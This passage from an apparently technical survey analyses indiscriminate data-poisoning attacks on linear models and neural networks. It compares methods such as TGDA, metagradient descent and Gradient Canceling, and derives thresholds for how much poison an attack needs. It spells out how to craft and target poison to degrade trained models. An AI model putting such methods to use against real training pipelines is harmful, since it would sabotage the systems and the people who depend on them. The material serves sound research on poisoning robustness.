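For data with many features, Suya and colleagues measure the same quantities along one direction, the weight vector $w_c$ of the clean model. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and size is the range of scores that permitted poison can have:

$$\mathrm{Sep} = \big|\,\mathbb E_{+}[w_c^\top x] - \mathbb E_{-}[w_c^\top x]\,\big|, \qquad \mathrm{Size} = \max_{x \in \mathcal F} w_c^\top x - \min_{x \in \mathcal F} w_c^\top x .$$

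SD is the standard deviation of the scores within the classes. Multiplying $w_c$ by a constant changes Sep, SD and Size but not the predictions, so only their ratios are comparable between datasets. Datasets with high Sep/SD and Sep/Size should be harder to poison.

| Dataset | Increase (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
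| Adult | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The ratios sort the datasets into the right groups. Only the two Enron datasets have a Sep/Size below the poison fraction of 0.03, which is roughly where the sign flips in the one-dimensional model. The order within each group is less reliable. Dogfish has a higher Sep/SD than MNIST 4–9 but loses slightly more accuracy, presumably because its poison points have more room to move. Neither ratio is enough alone to predict the damage. IMDB has a Sep/Size of only 0.002, yet Koh and colleagues' attacks added less error there than on Enron, which has a lower Sep/SD than IMDB's 2.57.

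Adult fits the pattern only because of how Suya and colleagues computed its ratios. They used only the test points that the clean model classifies correctly, reasoning that an attack can add errors only among those. When they included all test points, Adult's Sep/SD fell from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's. The choice of test points made little difference for the other datasets. It is defensible, but it makes Adult weaker support for the theory.

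Seven datasets, three of them drawn from MNIST and two from Enron, can show little more than a correlation, so Suya and colleagues also altered the MNIST 1–7 task. In one experiment, they let poison pixels range from 0 to $c$ instead of 0 to 1, which loosened the limit on the poison without changing the clean data. The added error rose from 2.4 points at $c = 1$ to 7.8 at $c = 5$ and 15.6 at $c = 10$. Images with pixel values above 1 could not exist, but the experiment shows that changing the feature bound alone can increase the damage more than sixfold.

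In another experiment, they replaced the digits furthest from the boundary with repeated copies of those nearest to it. The most extreme version lowered Sep/SD from 6.25 to 4.55 and raised the added error from 2.4 to 8.1 points, while the clean error stayed close to 1%. Sep/Size also fell, so the effect of separation cannot be isolated here.

Results with filters fit the same explanation. On Enron, two filters that discard unusual emails raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 but left Sep/SD at 1.18, and the attack still increased error by 25.6 points. Limiting where poisoned points could be placed therefore helped only a little while the classes stayed poorly separated.

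### Are the resistant datasets really resistant?

A low error under attack might only mean that nobody has found the right poison. Suya and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of a poisoned linear model, which for the hinge loss is

$$\text{error} \;\le\; L(w_c) + \varepsilon\,(1 + \mathrm{Size}),$$

where $L(w_c)$ is the average loss of the clean model on clean data. A better-separated dataset has a smaller first term, and a tighter feature bound makes the second term smaller. Unfortunately, the limit is loose. Even after a search for the weights that make it as low as possible, it was about 20.1% for MNIST 1–7 and 34.9% for Dogfish. The best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%.

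This calculation therefore doesn't rule out a much stronger attack on the digits. The attacks also don't appear to be the best possible. Suya and colleagues prove that, without a filter, the best attack never does less damage when it has more poison, yet on Enron several of the attacks did less damage at some higher poison fractions.

A hidden weakness in the digits is less likely because the four attacks got similar results despite working in different ways. Existing attacks also came close to the best possible attack in the one-dimensional simulations, where that attack is known. Steinhardt and colleagues' certified limit for the same two digits is further evidence against a hidden weakness, though it holds only for a victim whose filter knows the true class centres.

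### Two classes or ten

Most of the classical experiments had two classes, while the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments on networks had ten. Having more classes affects the attack in two ways that partly cancel out. Two digits make up about a fifth of MNIST, so an attacker whose poison equals 3% of the whole dataset can concentrate it on one pair of digits, where it equals about 15% of the clean data. But errors on those two digits also count for only about a fifth of the overall error rate. If damage grew in proportion to the amount of poison, the attacker would gain nothing by concentrating on one pair.

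The attacker gains from being able to choose which pair of digits to attack. A linear model for ten classes usually consists of ten classifiers, each separating one digit from the rest, and the attacker can pick the digits that lie closest together. Koh and colleagues added 6.2 points of error to a linear SVM on all ten digits. Suya and colleagues added 2.4 points on 1s and 7s and 6.6 on 4s and 9s. More classes do not seem to protect a linear model, so the ten classes in the network experiments probably do not explain why the networks lost so little accuracy.

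Suya and colleagues also applied their ratios to ten-class logistic regression, but the result is hard to use. They list a poisoned error of 30.6% for Lu and colleagues' 2022 attack, whereas Lu and colleagues report an error of 10.44% in their 2022 paper.

### The worst case for any learner

Older theoretical work examines how much harm poison can do when the attacker may also choose the most unfavourable data. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li studied a learner that requests examples one by one. Each time, with probability $\eta$, an adversary replaces the genuine example with any example it likes. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) counts this among the classic work on attacks that only try to raise the overall error.

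*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes this kind of noise from poisoning because chance decides which examples the adversary may replace and there is no fixed budget. The distinction matters little for an attacker who only adds examples, because in both cases the learner gets an ordinary clean sample with bad examples mixed in. Here $\eta$ corresponds to λ, the share of poison in the mixture.

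Kearns and Li prove that no learner can guarantee an error below $e$ if $\eta$ is at least $e/(1+e)$. Setting $\eta = \lambda$ and solving for $e$ gives $e = \lambda/(1-\lambda) = ε$. So in the worst case, the attacker can force an error as large as the poison fraction ε.

Suppose there are only two possible inputs, $u$ and $v$. Of every 100 genuine examples, 97 are $u$, whose label is known, and 3 are $v$, whose label the learner must discover. For every 100 genuine examples, the adversary adds 3 copies of $v$ with the wrong label. The learner now sees $v$ equally often with each label and cannot tell which is right. More data does not help, because the proportions stay the same. If the learner picks the wrong label, it errs on 3% of genuine inputs.

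If it answers at random on $v$ instead, it errs on 1.5% of inputs on average. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) states Kearns and Li's limit in a form that works out to this lower figure, ε/2. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that, given enough examples, some learner can get arbitrarily close to this error rate. The result covers any class of rules whose VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, is finite, as it is for linear classifiers.

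On filtered Enron, an SVM trained on clean data makes almost no mistakes, so the theory's assumption that some rule in the class is perfect nearly holds. With enough data, an ideal learner could therefore keep its error near 1.5% despite 3% poison, but the SVM's error was 33.3%. Most of the damage must come from the way an SVM learns, by minimising an unbounded loss, rather than from ambiguity that the poison creates in the data. Dataset properties such as separation matter because they determine how badly that learning method can go wrong.

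The worst case is a poor guide to how any particular dataset will fare. In the example, a single input makes up 3% of the data and is the only one whose label is in doubt. No single image makes up that much of MNIST. Diochnos describes this reliance on artificial distributions as a weakness of theories that must hold for all data. Researchers can often prove better results by making assumptions about the distribution. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, for example, gives an algorithm for linear classifiers with adversarial labels that relies on limits on how many points lie far out and how many lie close to a boundary. These limits resemble the properties that Suya and colleagues measure. Kearns and Li's limit also applies to both networks and linear models, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

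### What remains on the same data

Per unit of poison, the SVM runs displayed in 2012 lost at least 27 times as much accuracy as the network did in 2022. When Lu and colleagues tested logistic regression and the convolutional network with the same attack, data, poison fraction and pixel range, logistic regression lost only 2.5 times as much. Koh and colleagues' ten-digit SVM lost 5.6 times as much as the network, but their attacker could choose the labels and see the test set. Differences in data and settings therefore explain most of the original gap, but a severalfold gap remains.

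Separation might also explain part of the remaining gap, because it depends on how a model represents the data. A network's last layer is a linear classifier applied to the features its earlier layers compute. On the ten MNIST digits, Suya and colleagues found a lowest Sep/SD of 2.23 for a linear SVM using pixels and 4.58 for a convolutional network using its own features. The network may be harder to poison because its earlier layers have already separated the classes.

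They tested a version of this idea by training linear models to tell trucks from ships, using features from networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Deeper networks and longer training produced features with higher Sep/SD and Sep/Size ratios, and linear models using those features lost less accuracy to poison. The correlation between the added error and each ratio was −0.98. When the networks were trained without trucks or ships, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. The attacker could not influence the features in either version, whereas poison can change every layer of a network trained from scratch.

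Comparisons between different models fit the theory less well. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had a Sep/SD of 0.24 and a Sep/Size of 0.01, which should make it at least as vulnerable as the Enron SVM. But it lost only about 4.3 points of accuracy to Lu and colleagues' attack, while the SVM lost 31.9. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had higher ratios than the convolutional network on MNIST but lost more accuracy, even when Suya and colleagues used results from a stronger later attack. They conclude that the ratios can compare datasets under similar models but not under very different ones.

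A more direct test would be to train a deep network on the Enron emails with the same word counts, feature bound and 3% poison. If it also lost around 30 points of accuracy, the data would be the main explanation. Neither Suya and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues ran that experiment.

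## The case that the attacks are poorly optimised

After accounting for differences in data, a severalfold gap remains between linear models and networks, and some of it may come from the attacks. When an attack lowers accuracy only slightly, either no harmful poison exists within the budget, or it exists and the attack failed to find it. On the second explanation, poison that would badly damage a network exists, but current methods search for it poorly.

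The quality of the search for poison affects how much damage an attack does. On both the Enron SVM and the MNIST convolutional network, newer attacks did far more damage than older ones with the same amount of poison. But poor optimisation could explain any failed attack, so the case also requires evidence that the search goes wrong on networks in particular, and preferably an example of harmful poison that earlier searches missed.

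### When training has no single answer

Gradient attacks rely on the response derivative, which makes sense only if the data determine the trained weights. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023) shows that they do if each training step is a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of weights closer together. Training then ends at the same weights wherever it starts, and the response derivative exists. Gradient descent with small enough steps meets this condition if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a minimum amount in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has such a loss.

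Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that a deep network with more weights than training examples has many global minima. Which one it reaches depends on its starting weights and the details of training.

A model with two weights shows the problem. It predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and trains on squared error. The clean data are a hundred copies of the input $(1, 1)$ with the label 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit them perfectly, and these minima form a line. Adding a poison point at $(1, 1)$ with the label 1 moves the line to $w_1 + w_2 = 201/101$, or about 1.99. Gradient descent from $(0, 0)$ then ends at about $(0.995, 0.995)$, while gradient descent from $(3, -3)$ ends at about $(3.995, -2.005)$. Both models have the same training loss, but for the test input $(1, 0)$ the first predicts about 1 and the second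 about 4.

The Hessian is the same everywhere in the valley:

$$H = 101\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

It has no inverse, so the response derivative is undefined. If the attacker moves the poison point to $(1, 1.01)$, the model can fit all the data exactly, but only with the weights $(102, -100)$. If the attacker moves it to $(1, 0.99)$, the only minimum is at $(-98, 100)$. Shifting one coordinate by 0.01 moves each weight by about 100, in a direction that depends on the sign of the shift.

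Ordinary training would stop far from those minima. With the poison at $(1, 1.01)$, the valley floor slopes so gently that a thousand steps of size 0.005, starting from zero, end at about $(1.02, 0.97)$. The attacker needs to know how this end point moves as the poison changes, and cannot work that out from the exact minimum.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a small number $\mu$ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian so that it has an inverse. The prediction then depends on $\mu$. With $\mu = 0.001$, the formula predicts that moving the poison from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 1.01)$ lowers $w_2$ by about 5. With $\mu = 0.1$, it predicts a drop of about 0.05. In the thousand-step run, $w_2$ falls by only 0.025, which matches $\mu = 0.2$. Some value of $\mu$ fits because, as Bae and colleagues note, stopping early has a similar effect to penalising the weights when the loss is quadratic. For a real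 network, nobody knows the right amount of damping in advance, and a single value may not suit all directions.

### How well the derivative predicts retraining

Research on influence functions has tested this approximation on networks. An influence function estimates how the trained weights $\theta^*$ would change if one training example $z$ were missing:

$$\theta_{-z} - \theta^* \approx \frac1n\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*; z),$$

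where $n$ is the number of training examples and $H$ is now the Hessian of the average loss. The attacker's response derivative uses the same inverse Hessian, except that it tracks what happens when an example moves. Researchers can check an influence estimate by removing the example and training again.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, started with networks small enough that the Hessian could be computed exactly. They trained these networks on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and picked the test flower with the highest loss. They then compared the estimated effects of the most influential training examples with the effects measured by retraining, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when both put the examples in the same order.

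A network with one hidden layer of five neurons, trained with weight decay (a penalty on squared weights), gave a correlation of 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, and the correlation was 0.51 with damping of 0.001. Widening a network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also made the estimates worse. The loss curved more steeply in deeper networks, which makes a straight-line approximation less accurate.

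Neither approximation error in the Hessian nor different starting points can explain these failures, because Basu and colleagues computed the Hessian exactly and began each retraining run from the weights they had already trained. In a six-layer convolutional network trained with weight decay on a tenth of MNIST, the estimates for the most influential examples still correlated significantly with the effects measured by retraining. In deeper networks, the estimates were often wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, even the effects measured by retraining were noisy.

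Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, thought the cause of the fragility was still unclear. They re-examined the earlier experiments and the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate influence functions.

Bae and colleagues had already offered an explanation. They attribute the mismatch to five causes:

- Retraining starts from random weights, while the estimate describes a change around the weights already trained.
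- Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the old ones.
- The original training often stops before it reaches a minimum, so retraining also shows the effect of training for longer.
- The formula treats the response as a straight line.
- Software solves the linear system only approximately.

The first three causes accounted for most of the mismatch on tasks ranging from image classification to language modelling. For most networks, the last two together contributed at most a tenth as much error. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile. The functions accurately estimate what would happen if someone adjusted a trained network to drop one example while keeping its other predictions about the same. That estimate is still useful for finding mislabelled training examples.

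The derivative is less useful to an attacker whose victim trains from scratch, because the victim's new weights may be far from the old ones. It should be a better guide when the victim only fine-tunes an existing network. Bae and colleagues list data poisoning among the uses of their adjusted quantity, but the attacks they cite worked on convex models.

### Shortcuts in the attacks themselves

Attacks on networks also simplify the problem in ways that may make them miss effective poison. MetaPoison, for example, looks only two training steps ahead. In the flat valley, each step lowers $w_2$ by about 0.000025 in response to the shifted poison point, so the effect after two steps is only a five-hundredth of the effect after a thousand. An attacker who looks two steps ahead will favour poison that acts quickly, even if later training undoes the damage.

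The results of TGDA, which does not unroll training, depend on how far the simulated victim trains between the attacker's moves. When Lu and colleagues left the simulated victim untrained between moves, the poison lowered a three-layer network's accuracy by 0.02 points. With one training step per attacker step, the drop was 1.01 points, and with twenty it was 1.50. When the attacker and the victim both took twenty steps at a time, the drop was 1.19. Logistic regression also lost less accuracy with twenty steps each than with one attacker step and twenty training steps. If the search were close to the best poison, its results should not vary this much with the schedule.

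The attack also trains its simulated victim differently from the real one. The simulated victim keeps training from its previous weights, which is called a warm start, while the real victim starts from random weights. Lu and colleagues tried restarting the simulated victim for every update, but from weights trained on clean data rather than random ones. This reduced the damage to the convolutional network from 1.11 to 0.80 points. Grazzi and colleagues also found that a warm start can help in a poisoning experiment, although their own method, which restarts each time, remained competitive. A warm start makes the search easier, but it also fits the poison to a training path that the real victim will not follow.

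Lu and colleagues suggest that another limitation may be the generator that produces TGDA's poison, which may not be expressive enough to make very strong poison for networks. Its poison images for logistic regression looked clearly different from ordinary digits, while those for the networks looked almost unchanged.

The most drastic simplification is the zero-sum version of the problem, as in Steinhardt and colleagues' min-max attack, where attacker and victim compete over the same training loss. This makes the gradient much easier to compute:

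$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{dD_p} = \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial D_p} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w^*}}_{=\,0}\,\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial D_p}.$$

Training has already brought the slope with respect to the weights to zero, so the second term, which contains the response derivative, disappears. Without that derivative, the attacker cannot tell how the poison changes the model, and the objective can rise while the network still classifies every clean image correctly.

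When Lu and colleagues ran TGDA with this objective, logistic regression lost only 0.02 points of accuracy, while the three-layer network gained 0.03 and the convolutional network gained 0.42. They list the same two gains for the min-max attack, so these may not be separate measurements. The min-max attack did lower the accuracy of logistic regression, so a zero-sum objective can work on a convex model.

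Koh and colleagues' improved attack needs target parameters, which attackers usually obtain by training on flipped labels. Lu and colleagues explain that obtaining them this way is difficult for neural networks, because flipped labels barely reduce the networks' accuracy.

### Following the gradient through a whole training run

If these shortcuts make attacks miss harmful poison, an attack without them should find some. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, which computes the exact gradient of the final validation loss with respect to the poison by differentiating through every training update.

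Like back-gradient poisoning, their method works backwards from the end of training. Undoing the updates causes problems with numerical precision, so the method saves the weights at a few points and reruns training from the nearest saved point to recover the weights in between. With $T$ updates and a branching number $k$ that the user chooses, it runs training $1 + \log_k T$ times and stores on the order of $k \log_k T$ sets of weights. For a thousand updates and $k = 10$, that is four training runs and about thirty stored sets. Differentiating through each update takes additional computation.

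For standard training procedures, exact gradients were often infinite and generally did not help improve the poison. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to a rough optimisation landscape, in which the slope at one point is a poor guide to the slope a short distance away. To measure the roughness, they shifted the pixels of 1,000 training images a little in a random direction, then shifted them again by the same amount. They retrained the network after each shift and checked whether its weights had moved the same way both times, as most weights do when the training procedure is smooth.

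They then looked for changes to training that made it smoother. Wider networks helped, as did shrinking the outputs of the last layer and placing the batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values, before the nonlinear steps. These changes lowered accuracy only slightly, and the gradients of smoother training procedures were much more useful for raising the validation loss.

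In the poisoning test, the attacker could alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images but had to keep pixel values valid. At each step of the attack, Engstrom and colleagues trained a new network from random weights on reshuffled data, so the poison could not depend on one training run. Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%. The ratio of poisoned to clean images, ε, was about 2.6%, so the network lost more than five percentage points of accuracy for each percent of poison.

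A real victim would have no reason to use the smoothed procedure, so Engstrom and colleagues tested the same poison on a network with standard training. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This is the best evidence for the optimisation view. Poison that could lower an ordinary network's accuracy by about ten points existed, but gradients through ordinary training were a poor way to find it, so the attacker had to search with the smoothed procedure instead.

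Engstrom and colleagues describe their attack as an order of magnitude stronger than the best earlier one. They compare it with Gradient Canceling, which lowered accuracy by less than one point when its poisoned images were limited to valid pixel values. The advantage over TGDA looks smaller, because TGDA lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points on the same dataset with 3% poison, and the drop under the new attack is about two and a half times as large. That comparison isn't exact either, since TGDA adds images with correct labels, while the newer attack replaces existing images and can change their labels, even splitting one label between several classes.

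The experiment also did not include a linear model. A better search might increase the damage to linear models too, in which case the gap could remain. The result does show that deep networks can lose more than a few points of accuracy, and that earlier measurements were low partly because the attacks were weak.

### How far crude attacks get

If careful optimisation were the reason linear models are easy to poison, crude attacks on them should do much worse than elaborate ones. *The Hammer and the Nut*, an earlier paper by Cinà and others, tested whether attacks on linear classifiers need bilevel optimisation. According to the survey by Cinà and colleagues, a simple heuristic that also reduces the number of variables to search over achieved noticeable results with less computation. *The Hammer and the Nut* also found that the shape of the loss and other factors can make gradient attacks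 on linear classifiers slower and less effective. Attacks on linear models therefore do damage even though they run into optimisation problems too.

Heuristics may work on linear models because harmful poison is easy to guess there. For instance, a mislabelled point far from the boundary shifts the weights in a predictable direction. An attacker has no equally simple rule for a deep network, so heuristics' success on linear models does not show that networks lack harmful poison, though it does make it less likely that optimisation explains the whole difference.

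Targeted attacks are a more direct challenge, because they succeed on deep networks with approximations at least as crude as those in indiscriminate attacks. Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues published in 2021, uses a network already trained on clean data and never updates its weights $w$ during the attack. The attacker computes which change in the weights would make the network give a chosen wrong answer for one test image, $x_t$. They then alter the poison images, keeping their labels, until training on them would push the weights in the same direction:

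$$\nabla_w \mathcal L(D_p, w) \approx c\, \nabla_w \ell(w; x_t, y_{\text{wrong}}), \qquad c > 0.$$

Cinà and colleagues describe this method as effective against deep networks trained from scratch, even on large datasets. It needs neither an inverse Hessian nor unrolled training, and it ignores how the weights will change once the victim trains on the poison. The mismatch between the attacker's network and the victim's would therefore be expected to weaken it badly. Its effectiveness despite this means that an inaccurate prediction of the trained weights does not by itself prevent an attack from working.

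A defender of the optimisation view can reply that a targeted attack is easier because it has to change only one answer, which gives it a single direction to aim for. To lower overall accuracy, the attacker has to change thousands of answers, and the best directions for different images may conflict. Clean training examples similar to those images also counteract the attack's effect on the weights. An approximation that is good enough for one photograph may therefore be too crude for the whole test set. In 2022, Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied gradient matching as an indiscriminate attack of the kind they considered, and left it to future work.

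Fowl and colleagues had used a similar method to lower a network's overall accuracy, but they assumed that the attacker could alter a large fraction of the training set. Cinà and colleagues report that the attack reduced the network's performance by aligning gradients to make imperceptible changes to the training images. Crude optimisation can therefore be enough to harm overall accuracy when the attacker controls that much of the data, which suggests that the small share of data poisoned in the usual experiments is also part of the explanation.

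## The case that too little poison is allowed

Even a perfect search fails if no harmful poison exists within the amount the attacker is allowed to add. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) study which weights an attacker can make training produce with a given poison fraction, regardless of the attack algorithm.

They first show that harmful weights lie close to those of a trained network. Gradient-based parameter corruption, which Sun and colleagues published in 2020, overwrites a model's weights directly, without poison or retraining. It lowered the accuracy of an MNIST convolutional network by 24.78 points when it could change the weights by at most half their size, and by 86.15 points when it could change them by up to their full size. TGDA with 3% poison had moved the same network's weights by 74% of their size but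 lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points.

Logistic regression lost 22.55 and 70.87 points under the same two limits on overwriting. Someone who can overwrite a model's weights can therefore ruin the network about as easily as the linear model. An attacker who can only add data has to get training to produce those weights, which may take more poison than the usual 3%.

### Cancelling the clean gradient

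Let $w$ be the target parameters, $g(\mu)$ the average gradient of the loss at $w$ over the clean data, and $g(\nu)$ the average gradient at $w$ over the poison. Training can come to rest at $w$ only if the two cancel:

$$g(\mu) + \varepsilon\, g(\nu) = 0 .$$

Lu and colleagues call $w$ "poisoning reachable" if some permitted set of poison satisfies this equation. Koh and colleagues' KKT attack uses the same equation to find poison, while Lu and colleagues study when it has a solution. The equation requires only that $w$ be a stationary point, where the total gradient is zero, because a network's training may not end at a global minimum.

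The equation multiplies the poison's gradient by ε, so an attacker with half as much poison needs gradients twice as large. The loss function determines whether gradients that large are possible.

For logistic regression with two classes, it is convenient to fold the label into the input by writing $\tilde x = yx$. The loss on a point is then $\log(1+e^{-w^\top \tilde x})$, and its gradient is $-\tilde x/(1+e^{w^\top \tilde x})$. Write $t = w^\top \tilde x$ for the point's score, which is positive when the target weights classify the point correctly. Taking the dot product of $w$ with the gradient leaves a single number:

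$$\langle w, \nabla_w \ell \rangle = -\frac{t}{1+e^{t}} .$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a correctly classified point pushes them further out along $w$ with strength $t/(1+e^t)$. The push is weak for points near the boundary, where $t$ is small, and for points far on the correct side, which the model already fits well. It peaks at about 0.28, when $t \approx 1.28$. The exact maximum is $W(1/e)$, where Lambert's function $W(z)$ is the solution $u$ of $u e^u = z$.

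The clean data push back with strength $\langle w, g(\mu)\rangle$. Since each poison point can supply at most 0.28, the poison can balance them only if

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w, g(\mu)\rangle}{W(1/e)},\; 0\right\} .$$

If the poisoned fraction is below τ, no poison can make $w$ a stationary point, however extreme its inputs. If the attacker can use any input, a fraction of at least τ is enough. The attacker can place all the poison along the direction of the clean gradient, so that the poison's gradient points the opposite way, and then choose the distance at which the two gradients cancel.

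The lower bound in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* compares the target with other models. Calculating τ requires no training, only the average gradient over the clean data, evaluated at the target.

The hinge loss of an SVM also has a threshold. Ignoring the penalty on large weights, a correctly classified point inside the margin pushes with strength $t$ and a point beyond the margin does not push at all, so the maximum strength is 1 instead of 0.28. A threshold alone therefore cannot explain why some linear classifiers are easier to poison than networks.

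Least squares has no threshold. Its gradient is $(w^\top x - y)x$, whose dot product with $w$ is $t(t-y)$, where $t$ is now $w^\top x$. The attacker can make this as negative as necessary by giving a poison point a label far above its score, and can therefore reach any target with any amount of poison. In experiments by Lu and colleagues on two-dimensional data, the attack reached the target at every poison fraction they tried, and the poison points lay further from the clean data when there were fewer of them. But if labels can only be +1 or −1, as in classification, $t(t-y)$ never falls below −0.25, and there is a threshold again.

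### Three targets that make the same mistakes

Suppose the data are one-dimensional and every clean point equals 1 after being multiplied by its label. A positive weight then classifies every point correctly and a negative weight none. At weight $w$ the clean gradient is $-1/(1+e^w)$, which gives the following thresholds for three bad targets.

| Target weight | τ | Where the poison must be at ε = τ | ε needed if inputs stay between −1 and 1 |
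|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.63 | −1.28 | 2.72 |
| −0.1 | 0.19 | −12.8 | 1.11 |
| −0.01 | 0.018 | −128 | 1.01 |

All three targets have an accuracy of zero, but the one with the largest weight takes almost 150 times as much poison as the one with the smallest. Shrinking the weight changes only how confident the model is, and less poison is needed to outweigh the clean data when the model's wrong answers are less confident. With unlimited inputs, an attacker could make the poison budget as small as desired by choosing a weight even closer to zero.

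The last column shows how much poison the attacker needs when the features are bounded. If the attacker can place poison no further out than $B$, the fraction needed to turn the weight negative is just over $1/B$. For $B = 1$ the attacker needs more poison than there is clean data, and for $B = 128$ less than 1% is enough. Suya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for their two bell curves.

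An attacker can also do great damage without reaching the target. Suppose the attacker aims for a weight of −1 with ε = 1, well below the required 2.63. The best available poison is at −1.28, and training ends at a weight of about −0.21, which misses the target but still makes the model get everything wrong. So τ limits how closely an attacker can reproduce a chosen set of weights, but not how much accuracy the model loses.

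Lu and colleagues show the same thing with three clean data points, two positive and one negative. Reaching their target weights required a poison fraction τ of about 0.67, and with 0.52 their attack got stuck at every step size they tried. Dividing the target weights by 1.1 left the model's predictions unchanged but lowered τ to about 0.51, and the attack then succeeded immediately.

### Why the condition is weaker for networks

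For a network, ε ≥ τ is necessary but not sufficient. The last layer is linear, so the poison has to cancel its gradient for the same reason as before. The poison also has to cancel the gradients of all the earlier layers, which τ does not account for. The attacker chooses an image rather than its features, and there may be no image with the features that the cancellation requires. Even if every gradient cancels, training from random weights may end at a different stationary point.

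The proven threshold also falls as the number of classes grows. With $c$ classes and cross-entropy, the usual generalisation of the logistic loss, the constant $W(1/e)$ in the formula becomes $W((c-1)/e)$. This is about 1.10 for ten classes and 3.15 for 200, so the threshold is about a quarter of the two-class value for ten classes and one eleventh for 200. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report thresholds from the two-class formula, because it predicted their results better.

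One of their own experiments suggests that the two-class figure is not a real limit for ten classes. They took a logistic regression that TGDA had poisoned with ε = 1 and used its weights as a target. The threshold they list for this target is 2.33, although TGDA had produced the weights with less than half that much poison. The proven ten-class threshold, about 0.59, is consistent with the result. (The conflict would also disappear if TGDA's training had stopped well short of a stationary point.)

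Thresholds can also help explain why targeted attacks succeed with so little poison. At the weights of a fully trained clean model, the clean gradient is zero, and so is τ. Changing the prediction for one photograph may take only a small step away from those weights, while making thousands of predictions wrong takes a larger one. Xu and colleagues use τ to judge how hard a photograph is to poison. They take one gradient step from the clean network towards a chosen wrong class, just long enough to change the prediction, and calculate τ there. They report that this helps predict which wrong class is easiest to induce, without running any attack.

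### Gradient Canceling

Lu and colleagues turned the equation into an attack called Gradient Canceling. The attacker fixes the target weights, calculates the clean gradient there, and starts with a random sample of clean images. Gradient descent then changes the pixels to minimise

$$\tfrac12\, \lVert g(\mu) + \varepsilon\, g(\nu) \rVert^2 .$$

The attack leaves the labels unchanged. It extends Koh and colleagues' KKT attack to neural networks. Like that attack, it doesn't require simulating the victim's training or computing the response derivative.

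The attacker creates the targets by overwriting each model's weights rather than by training on flipped labels. The attacker tries several limits on the size of the weights and compares the damage on validation images, without seeing the test set. In the MNIST results below, the limit was the full size of the weights for logistic regression and half their size for the two networks.

The gradient-based method probably did not find the most harmful target weights. When changes were limited to 10% of the weights' size, it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.44 points, while random changes lowered it by 27.13 points. This comparison may not hold if the two methods measure size differently.

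After crafting the poison, Lu and colleagues trained a new model on the clean data and the poison together. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, and a ResNet-34 trained on the clean data has an accuracy of 66.65%.

| Model | Drop at the target weights | τ (two-class formula) | TGDA, ε = 3% | Gradient matching, ε = 3% | Gradient Canceling, ε = 3% |
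|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 1.15 | 2.79 | 3.33 | 22.97 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.03 | 2.48 | 1.50 | 2.82 | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 2.01 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 5.54 | 6.01 | 13.73 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 1.08 | 4.42 | 5.53 | 13.22 |

With the same amount of poison, Gradient Canceling did 2.5 to 9 times as much damage as TGDA. Even gradient matching, adapted from targeted attacks, did slightly more damage than TGDA on every model.

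None of the five targets was reachable with 3% poison, because their thresholds are all close to 100% or higher. Even the lower thresholds proved for ten or 200 classes are well above 3%. Yet at 3%, ResNet-18 lost 63% as much accuracy as it would have at the target weights. More poison increased the damage gradually. ResNet-18 lost 16.40 points at ε = 10% and 18.33 at ε = 100%, and ResNet-34 lost 16.11 and 20.15. When ε equaled the threshold τ, all five models came within two points of the drop at their target weights. The threshold predicts roughly when the attack reproduces a target, but most of the harm to the two deepest networks came from the first 3% of poison.

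Choosing a target closer to what the poison budget allows increases the damage. Halving the target weights of the MNIST models lowered τ from 1.15 to 0.54 for logistic regression and from 0.98 to 0.42 for the convolutional network. With 3% poison, the drop in accuracy rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points for logistic regression, from 9.55 to 12.03 for the convolutional network, and from 6.10 to 9.29 for the three-layer network. The table therefore understates the damage the same attack can do.

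### Poison that is not a valid image

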